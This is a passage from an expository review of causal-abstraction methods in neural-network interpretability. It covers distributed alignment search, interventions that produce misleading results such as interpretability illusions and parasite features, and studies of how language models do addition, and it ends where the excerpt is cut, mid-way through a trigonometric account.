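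Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that even swapping parts of a network's internal state between real inputs can take the network outside its normal states. Suppose two neurons' normal states fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues found such departures with three common intervention methods.

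A departure from natural states is harmless if movement in that direction doesn't affect later layers. But it can also activate pathways that ordinary inputs never use, and the output may then match the strategy's prediction for the wrong reason. Penalising departures while learning the alignment map is a partial remedy. In a large language model, this kept the altered states closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy.

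### Distributed alignment search

A network may spread one variable over many neurons and use each neuron for several variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with two neurons. The network should answer yes only if its inputs x and y are both 1. Its neurons compute

h₁ = .94x - .34y

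h₂ = .34x + .94y

and it answers yes if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The candidate strategy holds x and y separately and then checks that both are 1. Moving x from the source (1, 1) to the base (0, 1) should therefore change the answer from no to yes.

Copying h₁ from source to base gives .60 + .94 = 1.54, so the answer is still no. Copying h₂ gives -.34 + 1.28 = .94, also no. The pair (h₁, h₂) is (x, y) rotated by 20 degrees, so neither neuron is x. Rotating the state back makes x and y the two coordinates. Replacing x with its source value and rotating forward again gives .60 + 1.28 = 1.88, and the answer is yes.

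*Distributed alignment search* finds such a rotation automatically:

1. Choose a layer of the network and a number of dimensions, k, for the variable.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and multiply both hidden states (the lists of neuron values at that layer) by a rotation matrix R, which starts out random.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base state with those of the rotated source state. Rotate the result back and let the network finish.
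4. Compare the output with the strategy's prediction for the same swap, and adjust R by small steps that reduce the error. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. After many pairs, stop adjusting R and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

In symbols, step 3 is

h_new = R⁻¹[(I - D)R h_base + D R h_source]

where I leaves every coordinate as it is and D keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to zero. Step 5 matters because R can be very flexible. For a hidden state with 4,096 dimensions, it contains 16.8 million numbers, enough to fit accidental patterns in the training pairs. (The next section covers how such flexibility can confirm a wrong strategy.)

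Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a small network that compares two pairs of objects. It answers yes if both pairs match, as in (A, A, B, B), or if neither does, as in (A, B, C, D). One candidate strategy first works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Another stores only the identity of the first object and leaves all the comparisons to the end. Both strategies always give the correct answer, but the first scored up to 100% and the second no more than 55%. The first reached only 60% when the researchers searched for its variables in groups of neurons, without rotation. These scores come from the examples used to train the rotation, so they may be slightly too high.

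They also checked whether a variable breaks down into simpler ones by training a second rotation within the k-dimensional subspace that the first had found. In the small network, the subspace for "the first pair matches" contained no separable record of the first object. In a BERT model that judged sentence pairs differing in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", a variable for "the first word entails the second" scored 100%. But its subspace could be split almost perfectly into separate records of the two words. BERT was storing the two words at that point, so the perfect score did not show that it had already worked out the relation between them.

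### Four ways to judge a price

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran an early test on a much larger model, Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters that is weak by today's standards. They asked it to say yes only if a price lay between two bounds, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and it was right 85% of the time. They compared four candidate strategies using a version of distributed alignment search that also learns the number of dimensions.

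| Candidate | Intermediate variable | Best accuracy | Accuracy with a random rotation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower bound | Is the price above the lower bound? | .90 | about .50 |
| Both bounds | Is it above the lower bound? Is it below the upper bound? | .86 | about .50 |
| Midpoint | The midpoint between the bounds | .70 | about .60 |
| Range | The two bounds as a single unit | .72 | about .60 |

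All four strategies give the right answer on every item, but swaps can distinguish them. Suppose the base question is whether a price of $1 falls between $2 and $6, and the price in the source is above its lower bound. Moving "above the lower bound" from the source into the base should change the answer from no to yes, because $1 is also below $6.

The alignment map also worked on prompts it had not been trained on. After training on bounds of $5.49 and $8.49, it scored .94 on those bounds and .95 on bounds of $2.51 and $5.51. It scored .83 when the researchers put irrelevant text before the instruction, and also .83 when they changed Alpaca's answer options from "Yes" and "No" to "True" and "False". This is good evidence that the map identifies the result of a comparison rather than a feature of one prompt.

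The ranking of the candidates is less decisive. The first two both include the lower-bound variable, so the difference between .90 and .86 doesn't mean that Alpaca doesn't use the upper bound. The midpoint may have scored badly because Alpaca doesn't use it, or because Alpaca stores it in a form that no rotation can isolate. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this second possibility, and also that a perfect score might not identify one correct strategy. Each figure is also the best result from seven layers, many positions in the prompt and three training runs, so it is somewhat inflated.

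### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Results like these are hard to compare when every study chooses its own tasks and swaps. Part of *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), uses fixed tasks and pairs of inputs to test methods for locating the variables of a given strategy. The main test leaves out items that the model answers incorrectly.

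For multiple-choice questions, the proposed strategy first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the correct answer to the base question is D, the fourth choice. The source question labels its choices P, Q, R and S, and the correct answer is Q, the second choice. If the swapped state holds the position, the model should answer B. If it holds the letter, the model should answer Q, which isn't among the base question's choices. Ordinary accuracy couldn't separate the two variables, because a model that answers correctly has both the right position and letter.

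On simple questions about colours, distributed alignment search in the best layer located the position with 91% accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B, 93% in Gemma 2 2B and 100% in Qwen 2.5 0.5B. On school science questions, it reached 84% in Llama and 88% in Gemma. Accuracy averaged over layers was between 74% and 78% in all five cases, as one would expect if the models represent the position only at some stages of the computation.

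The benchmark's addition task gave much weaker results. The proposed strategy for two-digit sums is the one taught at school, with a variable for the carry. In 17 + 25 = 42, the ones digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1. In 30 + 47, the carry is 0. If the model uses this strategy, replacing the carry in the first sum with that 0 should change the answer from 42 to 32.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
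| --- | --- | --- |
| Distributed alignment search, best layer | 65% | 35% |
| Swapping the whole hidden state, best layer | 45% | 35% |

Mueller and colleagues consider the Gemma results no better than chance and see only faint signs of success in Llama. They suggest the difference arises because Llama's tokenizer encodes a multi-digit number as one token, while Gemma's splits it into digits. The models may have no carry variable, or they may store it in a way that a rotation can't isolate. We can use a low score to reject the combination of a strategy, a location and a type of alignment map, but not to tell which of the three is wrong.

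Distributed alignment search was the best method overall. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a large set of features of which only a few are active at once, did no better than ordinary neurons. The comparison isn't entirely even, because distributed alignment search learns its dimensions from the strategy's predictions, while sparse autoencoders learn their features without them.

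### Different strategies on different inputs

If 70% of swaps succeed, the strategy may be roughly right for every input, or exactly right for some inputs and irrelevant to the rest. An early response was to look for sets of inputs on which the strategy holds. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) reports four large sets on which BERT's behavior matched the predictions of a simple algorithm for sentence pairs. Requiring every swap within a set to succeed is strict, because a single failure disqualifies the set.

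Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, allow some failures and assign different inputs to different strategies. They trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers between 1 and 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. Up to layer 4, the three numbers were still separate, and by layer 11 only their total was left. In between, variables for partial sums such as x + y succeeded on some swaps and failed on others. The researchers combined candidates as follows:

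1. For each candidate, run the swaps between every pair of inputs in both directions, and score the pair 0, .5 or 1 according to how many succeed.
2. Set a minimum accuracy, such as .90. For each candidate, rank the inputs by their total score and add them to a group one at a time, stopping before the average accuracy within the group falls below the minimum.
3. Assign the largest group to its candidate, remove those inputs and repeat.
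4. Assign any remaining inputs to a trivial model that makes no claim about intermediate steps.

The *strength* of the combined hypothesis is the share of inputs assigned to a non-trivial candidate. A stricter minimum makes the hypothesis more accurate but usually leaves more inputs unexplained.

In a second task, GPT-2 Small evaluated 64 logical expressions, such as "not (X and not Y)". When Pîslar and colleagues required 100% accuracy, single candidates in some comparisons covered at most half of the inputs, while a combination of two candidates covered 75% in one case and 88% in another. When they required at least 80% accuracy, all single candidates and combinations covered every input.

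Some of this improvement comes from forming the groups based on which swaps succeed. The result would be more convincing if the groups followed a rule stated in advance and the rule held for new inputs. The groups may also reflect differences in how far the computation has progressed by a given layer, rather than different strategies.

This approach could help with the earlier case of a network that uses take-the-best when the cues agree and a weighted sum when they conflict. Swaps between two items whose cues agree can create a conflict inside the network. For example, after swapping only the partial result for cue 1 from the source (+1, 0, 0, 0) into the base (0, -1, -1, -1), take-the-best predicts A and the weighted additive rule predicts B.

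On the ordinary item with these cues, (+1, -1, -1, -1), the network would use its weighted sum. After the swap, it can stay in take-the-best mode if it has already detected that the base's cues agree and stored this fact somewhere else. If it answered A after the swap and B on the ordinary item, that would reveal the change of strategy, which choices alone could not. However, the swapped state is unusual because its parts occur naturally but not in this combination.

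### How many swaps are enough

Studies often report interchange intervention accuracy as a single number, without a margin of error. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats it as an estimate of an average over a stated population of inputs and swaps. If the researcher fixes the number of independent swaps, n, in advance, then with probability 1 - δ the error is at most

√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

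For 1,000 swaps and 95% confidence (δ = .05), the margin is 4.3 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point takes about 18,400 swaps.

This formula isn't valid if the researcher checks the score repeatedly and stops when it looks good. To allow repeated checks, Asiaee replaces δ with 6δ/(π²n²), which sums to δ over all n. The resulting interval is valid at every point during the test, but its margin is 9.5 points after 1,000 swaps. A less conservative method narrows the interval when the results vary little. In one case, this method needed 64 swaps to establish that the accuracy was at least 90%, while the simpler method needed 1,141.

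Reporting the best of many locations also requires a correction. The simplest is to divide δ by the number of locations. With 100 locations and 1,000 swaps at each, this raises the margin from 4.3 to 6.4 points. The swaps must also be independent. Fifty prompts make 2,450 ordered pairs, but they contain much less information than 2,450 independent draws.

An accuracy figure means little unless the study also describes how it chose the swaps. Asiaee tested simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits, swapping each retained neuron with a certain probability. One version, which kept 256 of the 512 neurons in a layer, scored 99% when the probability was 0.1 and 69% when it was 0.5.

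A narrow interval also does not show that the strategy is right. In the running example, the weighted additive rule scores 86% on a network that uses take-the-best, and more swaps would only make that estimate more precise.

### What language models do with hidden Markov models

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combined behavioural and internal tests to find out how language models predict sequences. The sequences came from *hidden Markov models*, processes with a hidden state that changes at random and produces a visible symbol at each step. For example, the hidden state could be the weather, and the symbol could be a colleague arriving with or without an umbrella. The best possible predictor knows the process and updates the probability of each hidden state after every symbol.

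The researchers first compared the predictions of 12 pretrained models with those of several known algorithms, across 75 processes. With long enough sequences, the models usually came close to the best possible predictions, but no single algorithm matched them throughout. Three classes of algorithm remained plausible:

- *Linear n-gram* methods learn a weight for each of the last n symbols.
- *Non-linear n-gram* methods learn weights for combinations of those symbols.
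- *Spectral* methods track an internal state using the frequencies of single symbols, pairs and triples.

Dai and colleagues also showed that a transformer can carry out all three, which left open which of them the models actually use.

The study trained probes on Qwen3-1.7B to recover the quantities that each algorithm would compute, such as its current prediction or its estimate of the hidden state. It then used three methods to replace parts of the model's internal state with information from a different sequence. The first replaced the model's whole hidden state at one layer and position. The second replaced only the directions in which that state varied most, and the third made the smallest edit that would change the probe's output to the new value. If the model uses the quantity, its next prediction should move towards the one that the new value implies.

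Probes often recovered a quantity even when replacing it had little effect on the model. One such quantity was the prediction of a bigram rule, which uses only the last symbol. In a process with a slowly changing hidden state and noisy symbols, a probe could easily recover this prediction, but replacing it had almost no effect. In a process where the last symbol nearly revealed the hidden state, replacing the bigram prediction steered the model almost as well as replacing the optimal estimate did. The model seems to rely on different information in the two cases.

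The optimal estimate of the process's hidden state gave a similar result in the slowly changing process. Probes could recover the estimate from the first few layers, but replacing even the model's whole hidden state there did not steer the prediction, probably because later layers can still read the original information from earlier positions in the sequence. Another model, OLMo-2-1B, predicted poorly. A probe recovered the optimal estimate well from it, but none of the replacements steered its prediction.

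The n-gram quantity had a stronger effect across the two processes than the bigram and spectral quantities. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models use something like a learned n-gram rule over a limited window, even when a longer history would help. The evidence for this algorithm is suggestive at best. The n-gram quantity they replaced was the algorithm's prediction for the next symbol, so a successful replacement shows that the model represents a prediction at that point, but not how it computes it. The learned weights would be more specific to the algorithm, but the main evidence for them is a probe.

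The evidence was stronger for a small transformer trained on a single process with three hidden states. Its attention fell mostly on recent symbols, and the weights that turned the transformer's hidden state into a prediction were nearly identical to those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight symbols.

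## How an internal test can confirm a strategy the model does not use

A candidate strategy can have high interchange intervention accuracy even if the network doesn't compute its answer from that strategy's variables, although researchers read a high score as a sign that it does. The alignment map may be so flexible that it supplies the strategy itself, several incompatible strategies may score equally well, or the intervention may change the answer through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

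### When the map does the work

Distributed alignment search restricts the alignment map to rotations of the hidden state. The general definition of causal abstraction has no such restriction and allows any reversible map from hidden states to new coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with unrestricted maps, every network matches every algorithm that gives the same answers. The proof makes five assumptions:

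1. The possible inputs form a list, even if it is endless, as all strings of text do.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different hidden states.
3. At every layer, some hidden states lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

They consider these assumptions reasonable, although they note that the second and third fail in some settings.

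The running example illustrates the theorem. Suppose a network adds up the cues with weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 and never computes which cue first distinguishes the options. A researcher tests whether it uses take-the-best, whose variable is the position of that cue. Since different items produce different hidden states, a flexible enough map can rewrite each state as two coordinates, the position and a label for the item.

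Moving the position from the source (0, -1, 0, 0) into the base (+1, -1, 0, 0) changes the base's position from 1 to 2, so take-the-best reads the base's second cue and predicts B. No item combines position 2 with this base's label, so the map can turn the combination back into any unused hidden state, including one that makes the network answer B. The map can do the same for every other swap. Take-the-best then scores 100% on a network that only adds, because the map contains a lookup table of take-the-best's predictions.

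The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from examples. Sutter and colleagues tested whether they could learn one by training non-linear maps and measuring their accuracy on new swaps. They began with the task of comparing two pairs of objects. With rotations, the strategy of first checking whether each pair matches scored much lower in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network kept its variables. With non-linear maps, it scored nearly 100% in every layer, and over 80% even on untrained networks with random weights.

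The strategy that stores the first object's identity stayed at around 50% even with non-linear maps. A map could fit this strategy only when trained on 1,000 swaps instead of 1.28 million, and then only on those 1,000 swaps. A perfect map can therefore be unattainable in practice.

Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on *indirect object identification*, the Mary-and-John task described earlier, where the model must give the name that isn't repeated. The candidate algorithm has one variable, which records whether the first or the second name is repeated. With a non-linear map, the algorithm reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size, even though these models can't do the task and so don't satisfy the theorem's fifth assumption.

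The new test sentences reused names from the training sentences. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, the map for the random model failed, while the map for the trained 410-million-parameter model still reached 100%. The perfect score on random models therefore seems to depend on memorising names.

This leaves what Sutter and colleagues call the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Allowing every map lets a researcher confirm any strategy, but allowing only linear maps misses any variable that the network stores in another form, and there is no agreed way to choose a point in between. In the Pythia experiments, the scores of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. This seems a good reason to prefer linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify this intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's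 accuracy on the task, so the maps themselves may have learned some of the task.

A test that allows only linear maps can miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, though this problem may be less serious for language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. It also treats the choice of permitted maps as part of the claim that a network implements an algorithm. On that view, the claim that a model uses take-the-best is incomplete until the researcher says which maps the test allowed.

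### Several perfect explanations of one network

Even when the map is restricted, more than one strategy can pass the test. Méloux and colleagues, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

Many algorithms compute XOR. One works out "at least one input is 1" and "both inputs are 1", then answers 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Another works out "only the first input is 1" and "only the second input is 1", then answers 1 if either is true. The two algorithms imply predictions about different groups of neurons, so one network can satisfy both sets of predictions.

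The researchers tested two algorithms on every group of neurons and found 159 alignment maps with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm. They also worked in the other direction, starting from the 85 parts of the network that compute XOR without the rest. On average, the neurons in each part could be consistently read as logic gates in 535.8 ways, for a total of 45,543.

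The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect maps rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of logic-gate readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect map.

These totals overstate how uncertain the strategy is because they count every location separately. If a network keeps two copies of the same value, two maps can both correctly describe the same algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the alignment map between a given network and algorithm is not unique. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions doesn't establish where a variable is. The finding that two different algorithms both got perfect scores is a more serious problem for diagnosing a strategy.

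XOR is also an unusually weak test. It has only four inputs, apart from small amounts of added noise, so a wrong algorithm has few chances to fail. Networks that had to compute several logic functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. Richer tasks may narrow the choice, but nobody has shown that they narrow it to one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that could each do those layers' job.

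Méloux and colleagues also consider the reply that an explanation may not need to be unique. On this view, if an explanation predicts what the network will do and lets people control it, the existence of a second one is no objection. Physicists, for example, accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which use different terms but predict the same motions.

The reply is persuasive when the two explanations agree on every input and every edit that anyone cares about. It is less useful for predicting what a loan model will do in a new market, where take-the-best and a weighted sum may lead to different decisions. In that case, two perfect scores mean that we can't tell from the swaps made so far which strategy the model uses.

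### Pathways that open only during the swap

An algorithm can also pass because the swap creates an effect that the network doesn't produce by itself. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an *interpretability illusion* and explain it with a network that copies its input x to its output through three neurons:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

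Only the third neuron affects the output. The first changes with the input but isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected to the output but is always 0.

With 3 as the base and 5 as the source, swapping h₃ changes the output from 3 to 5, as it should. A swap along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ gives the same output. The two runs differ by 2 on h₁ and by 0 on h₂, and the swap adds half of their total to each neuron, so h₁ goes from 3 to 4 and h₂ from 0 to 1. The output is then 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, as if the researcher had found the neuron that carries x, although h₃ still holds 3.

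Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. Earlier research had traced how the model passes along the position of the repeated name, and an MLP layer (a layer of neurons) on that route contributed almost nothing. Makelov's team still found a direction in that layer that controlled the answer, using distributed alignment search. For comparison, they used the same method to find a direction in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. The table shows how much of the correct name's lead over the other name each swap removed. A value above 100% means the wrong name is ahead on average.

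| What they swapped | MLP layer | Residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole state | -8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The MLP layer as a whole slightly helped the correct name, yet intervening on one direction inside it removed nearly half of that name's lead. Removing the part of the direction that later computations ignore eliminated most of this effect. That part can't affect anything alone, so it must have supplied the difference between the two runs, as h₁ does in the small network. For a direction in the residual stream, removing the corresponding part made little difference. An MLP layer has many dimensions in which such illusions can arise. This one has 3,072 neurons but writes into only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect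 on the output.

Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and others disputed the diagnosis in 2024. According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), Wu's group argued that a genuine representation can overlap with directions that later layers ignore, so the overlap alone doesn't make it an illusion. They also argued that the direction still does what users need, since it predicts and controls the model's answers. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in their three-neuron network are somewhat arbitrary, because rotating its coordinates turns the "illusory" direction into the genuine one. But they reply that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

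The learned direction's overlap with ignored directions is weak evidence of an illusion. Stronger evidence is that swapping the whole MLP layer didn't move the answer in the intended direction. That result counts heavily against the learned direction as an explanation of what the model does without intervention.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain more generally how a part can have a larger effect than the whole. Let Δ be the change in the hidden state from base to source, and g the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to each coordinate. For small changes,

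effect of swapping the whole state = g · Δ

effect of swapping along direction d = (g · d)(d · Δ)

where d has length 1 and the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1). The whole swap has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between Δ and g has an effect of 1.21, and the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of -.21. The two add up to 1, so the first exceeds the whole only because the researcher leaves out the second.

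The usual training objective for distributed alignment search keeps rewarding a larger effect, so it favours such directions. In a small Qwen model that judged a film review, the learned direction in the final hidden state moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire review did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, to target the effect the network really produces, most of the excess disappeared. The same inflation could explain why the direction in GPT-2's residual stream scored 140.7% when the whole state scored 123.6%, since even a genuine direction can have an exaggerated effect.

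### A carry variable that addition can do without

In the three-neuron network, the part of the direction that steers outputs is inactive on every input. Sutter, Yao and colleagues show that this part doesn't have to be inactive. A *parasite feature* combines a direction that separates inputs with an unrelated direction that steers outputs, and the model can use each of them for something.

In English, the verb depends on the subject's number, not its gender. As a deliberately absurd first example, the researchers looked for a map under which gender would determine the verb, so that moving the gender of "The woman" into "The man next to the counter" would change the next word from "is" to "are". They found such a map in a Pythia model with a billion parameters.

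Such maps work by reading a difference along one direction and writing it along another. When a researcher swaps one coordinate of a linear map, the new hidden state is

h_new = h_base + [r · (h_source - h_base)] u

where r is the direction the map reads and u the direction it writes. In a rotation, r and u are the same. To connect two perpendicular directions, it must use a direction between them, which transfers at most half of the difference, as in the three-neuron network. A general linear map can write along a different direction and amplify the difference as much as it needs to.

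For example, suppose that sums with a carry lie at +1 along some direction and sums without one lie at -1, and that moving the state by -6 along a perpendicular direction happens to lower the answer by 10. Replacing a carry with no carry changes the position along the first direction by -2. A rotation can turn this change into a move of no further than -1 along the second direction, but a linear map that amplifies it by 3 produces the -6 needed to lower the answer by 10.

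Sutter and colleagues proved that a suitable linear map exists whenever some amplification is large enough that the difference between the groups changes the output, but small enough that differences within a group don't. The two directions don't need to be causally connected. A similar theorem holds for rotations, under stricter conditions.

A false variable is most worrying when it looks plausible. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, but rotations had failed to locate a convincing carry variable in it. The researchers allowed slightly more freedom by following the rotation with a linear map on two coordinates, one of which they swapped. In their example, the base is 27 + 64 = 91 and the source is 18 + 11 = 29, which has no carry, so the swap should change the answer from 91 to 81. With the new map, such swaps succeeded with high accuracy. From this result alone,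 a researcher would wrongly conclude that Llama carries the one, as schoolchildren do.

Three further tests suggest that the model does not use this strategy. In the first, the researchers removed both coordinates from the model's state, and accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions instead left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13. The two coordinates may therefore contribute a little, but addition doesn't depend on them.

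In a second test, the same distinction between sums could shift the answer by any number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy. With a shift of 7, for instance, the swap above would turn 91 into 84. No method of addition has a carry worth 7, so success with a shift of 10 is poor evidence that the model uses a real carry.

Third, they mapped the *intervention landscape* by moving randomly chosen prompts to points all over the plane formed by the two coordinates and recording how the answer changed at each point. If the plane held the carry, moving a sum with a carry to where the sums without one lie should lower its answer by 10. Instead, both groups lay in a region where the answer didn't change, and the regions that raised or lowered it by 10 lay along a perpendicular diagonal. The researchers also mapped the grammatical number of the subject, a variable that models do use. In that map,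 singular and plural prompts each lay inside the region that produced their own verb form.

The case against this carry variable is strong, but Llama might still store a carry in some other form. Sutter and colleagues also admit that causal independence between two directions in a network is hard to define. A carry and a change of 10 are related in arithmetic, unlike gender and verb number in English, so the conclusion here depends on the shifts of 1 to 9 and the landscape.

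Checking whether swaps push the network outside its normal states would help with some of these cases. Makelov and colleagues saw the MLP layer's output move outside its usual range, and Grant and colleagues' work on such departures covers illusions of this type. But a parasite feature can steer along a direction that is active on other inputs. The altered state may then look normal, even though the model would never reach it from this input.

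### Checks and what they miss

Testing the map on new inputs is the easiest way to guard against the map acting as a lookup table. The new inputs have to differ in whatever the map could have memorised, as the experiment with names showed. The running example would need new cover stories as well as new combinations of cues. Parasite features can still pass this test. In another experiment, Sutter, Yao and colleagues made a review's topic (film or food) control whether Llama called the review positive or negative, and the map still worked on nouns and adjectives that it had not seen in training.

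A random-network control repeats the whole search on an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy scores as well as the trained network, the score is not evidence of what the network learned. A low score on the copy is less informative, because illusions and parasite features can rely on directions that only training creates. In that case, the copy scores low even though the trained network's result is spurious.

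Limiting the map makes it harder to fit a strategy the model doesn't use, but it can also hide one the model does use. If a rotation fails and a more flexible map succeeds, either the model represents the variable in a complicated form or the extra flexibility produced the match. Limiting the map also doesn't rule out false matches, since Makelov and colleagues found their illusion with a single direction, which is about as simple as a map can be.

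Swapping the whole state at the same place requires no training, so its effect is easy to compare with that of swapping only the learned part. An effect that appears only with the learned part is suspect. But swapping the whole state can also have no effect because two genuine signals cancel out, and a spurious direction can pass this check if the state also contains a genuine one. In the three-neuron network, swapping all three neurons gives 5, the same result as swapping along the false direction.

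Ablation tests whether the model needs the part located using the map. If performance holds up without that part, it is probably not essential, although other components sometimes compensate for a missing one. If performance collapses, the model needs something there, but not necessarily the variable the researcher had in mind. Ablation results are also impossible to interpret for a behaviour that the model never shows, such as choosing a verb by gender.

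The intervention landscape gives more detail because it shows whether natural inputs lie where the strategy implies they should. It is easy to read for a yes-or-no variable in a plane. It would be much harder to read for a variable with many values, such as a weighted sum, or for a subspace with dozens of dimensions, since any two-dimensional picture leaves out most of that subspace.

Researchers should also test rival algorithms, using the same map and the same amount of training, and include both serious alternatives and some that nobody believes the model uses. For a model that may use take-the-best, a researcher could try to make the cover story (loans or cities) determine whether the model picks A or B. If that works, the map is too permissive to support any claim about cues. Even if it fails, a plausible variable could still pass the test for a spurious reason.

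The choice of interventions matters as much as the choice of candidate models. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing interventions automatically. The method keeps a list of candidate models, makes an intervention on which the remaining candidates disagree, and removes those that predicted the wrong result. It stops when no permitted intervention can separate the remaining candidates. If the true model was on the list, every remaining candidate is guaranteed to agree with it on all permitted interventions, including untested ones.

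The method was tested on networks trained to recognise digits in images where ink colour was correlated with the size of the digit. Ordinary images couldn't show whether a network used shape or colour, but an average of 13.6 edits per image was enough to tell. The method's guarantee can fail without warning if the true model isn't among the candidates. This happened when a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on. Twenty extra random interventions refuted 69% of the guarantees that covered that unit.

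## Arithmetic in language models as a test case

Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, but the carry variable that researchers located in it was spurious, which leaves open how it and other language models add. Addition is a good test of methods for diagnosing a model's strategy because the correct sum is always known, and so is one correct procedure, adding the columns from the right and carrying. Researchers have nevertheless described language models as adding with a collection of heuristics, with trigonometry, and with two parallel calculations.

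### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on problems such as 226 - 68 with numbers up to 300. Each number was a single token, so the model had to produce the whole answer in one forward pass.

They first looked for the *circuit*, a small part of the model that can do the task without the rest. They replaced the output of one component at a time with its output on a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the last position, and the MLP layers in the second half of the model compute the answer there. With all other components fixed at their average output, the circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough.

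Many of these neurons responded to a pattern that a person can recognise. One was active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it raised the probability of answers in that range. To classify the neurons systematically, the researchers compared each one with a long list of candidate patterns:

1. Choose a pattern, such as "the first number is between 0 and 50", and list the problems that fit it. Call the number of such problems k.
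2. Record how strongly the neuron responds to every problem. If the pattern concerns the answer, multiply each response by how much the neuron's output favours the correct answer.
3. Take the k problems with the highest values.
4. If at least 60% of them are on the list from step 1, label the neuron with that pattern.

This gave at least one label to 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. Labels for broad patterns are less reliable because the threshold is much easier to reach for them. Half of all problems have an even first number, so a neuron whose activity was unrelated to evenness would still overlap with that pattern by about 50%. The overlap would be only 20% for "the first number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5".

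Rules of this kind could together solve 226 - 68, even if none could do so alone. If one set of neurons raises the scores of answers between 150 and 180 and another raises the scores of answers ending in 8, then 158, 168 and 178 get both increases. If a third set raises the scores of answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, only 158 gets all three. Each rule adds a little to the right answer's score, and the order of the rules doesn't matter. Nikankin and colleagues therefore call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics", as opposed to a robust algorithm or a store of memorised answers.

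Two ablations tested this account. The first switched off all the neurons with a given label and compared accuracy on 100 problems that fitted the label with accuracy on 100 that didn't. Accuracy fell more on the problems that fitted, by an average of 29 percentage points from a starting level of 95%. The second took one problem at a time and switched off neurons whose labels fitted it. This lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose labels didn't fit. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 fitting neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, both in the final model and at every earlier checkpoint tested.

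The ablations are good evidence that the labelled neurons matter for the problems that match their labels. They are weaker evidence that no algorithm connects the neurons, because removing the relevant parts of an organised procedure would have the same effect.

### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models place each number along a line and on several circles at once, a shape that the researchers call a generalised helix. The internal state for a number a is approximately a linear function of nine values:

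a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

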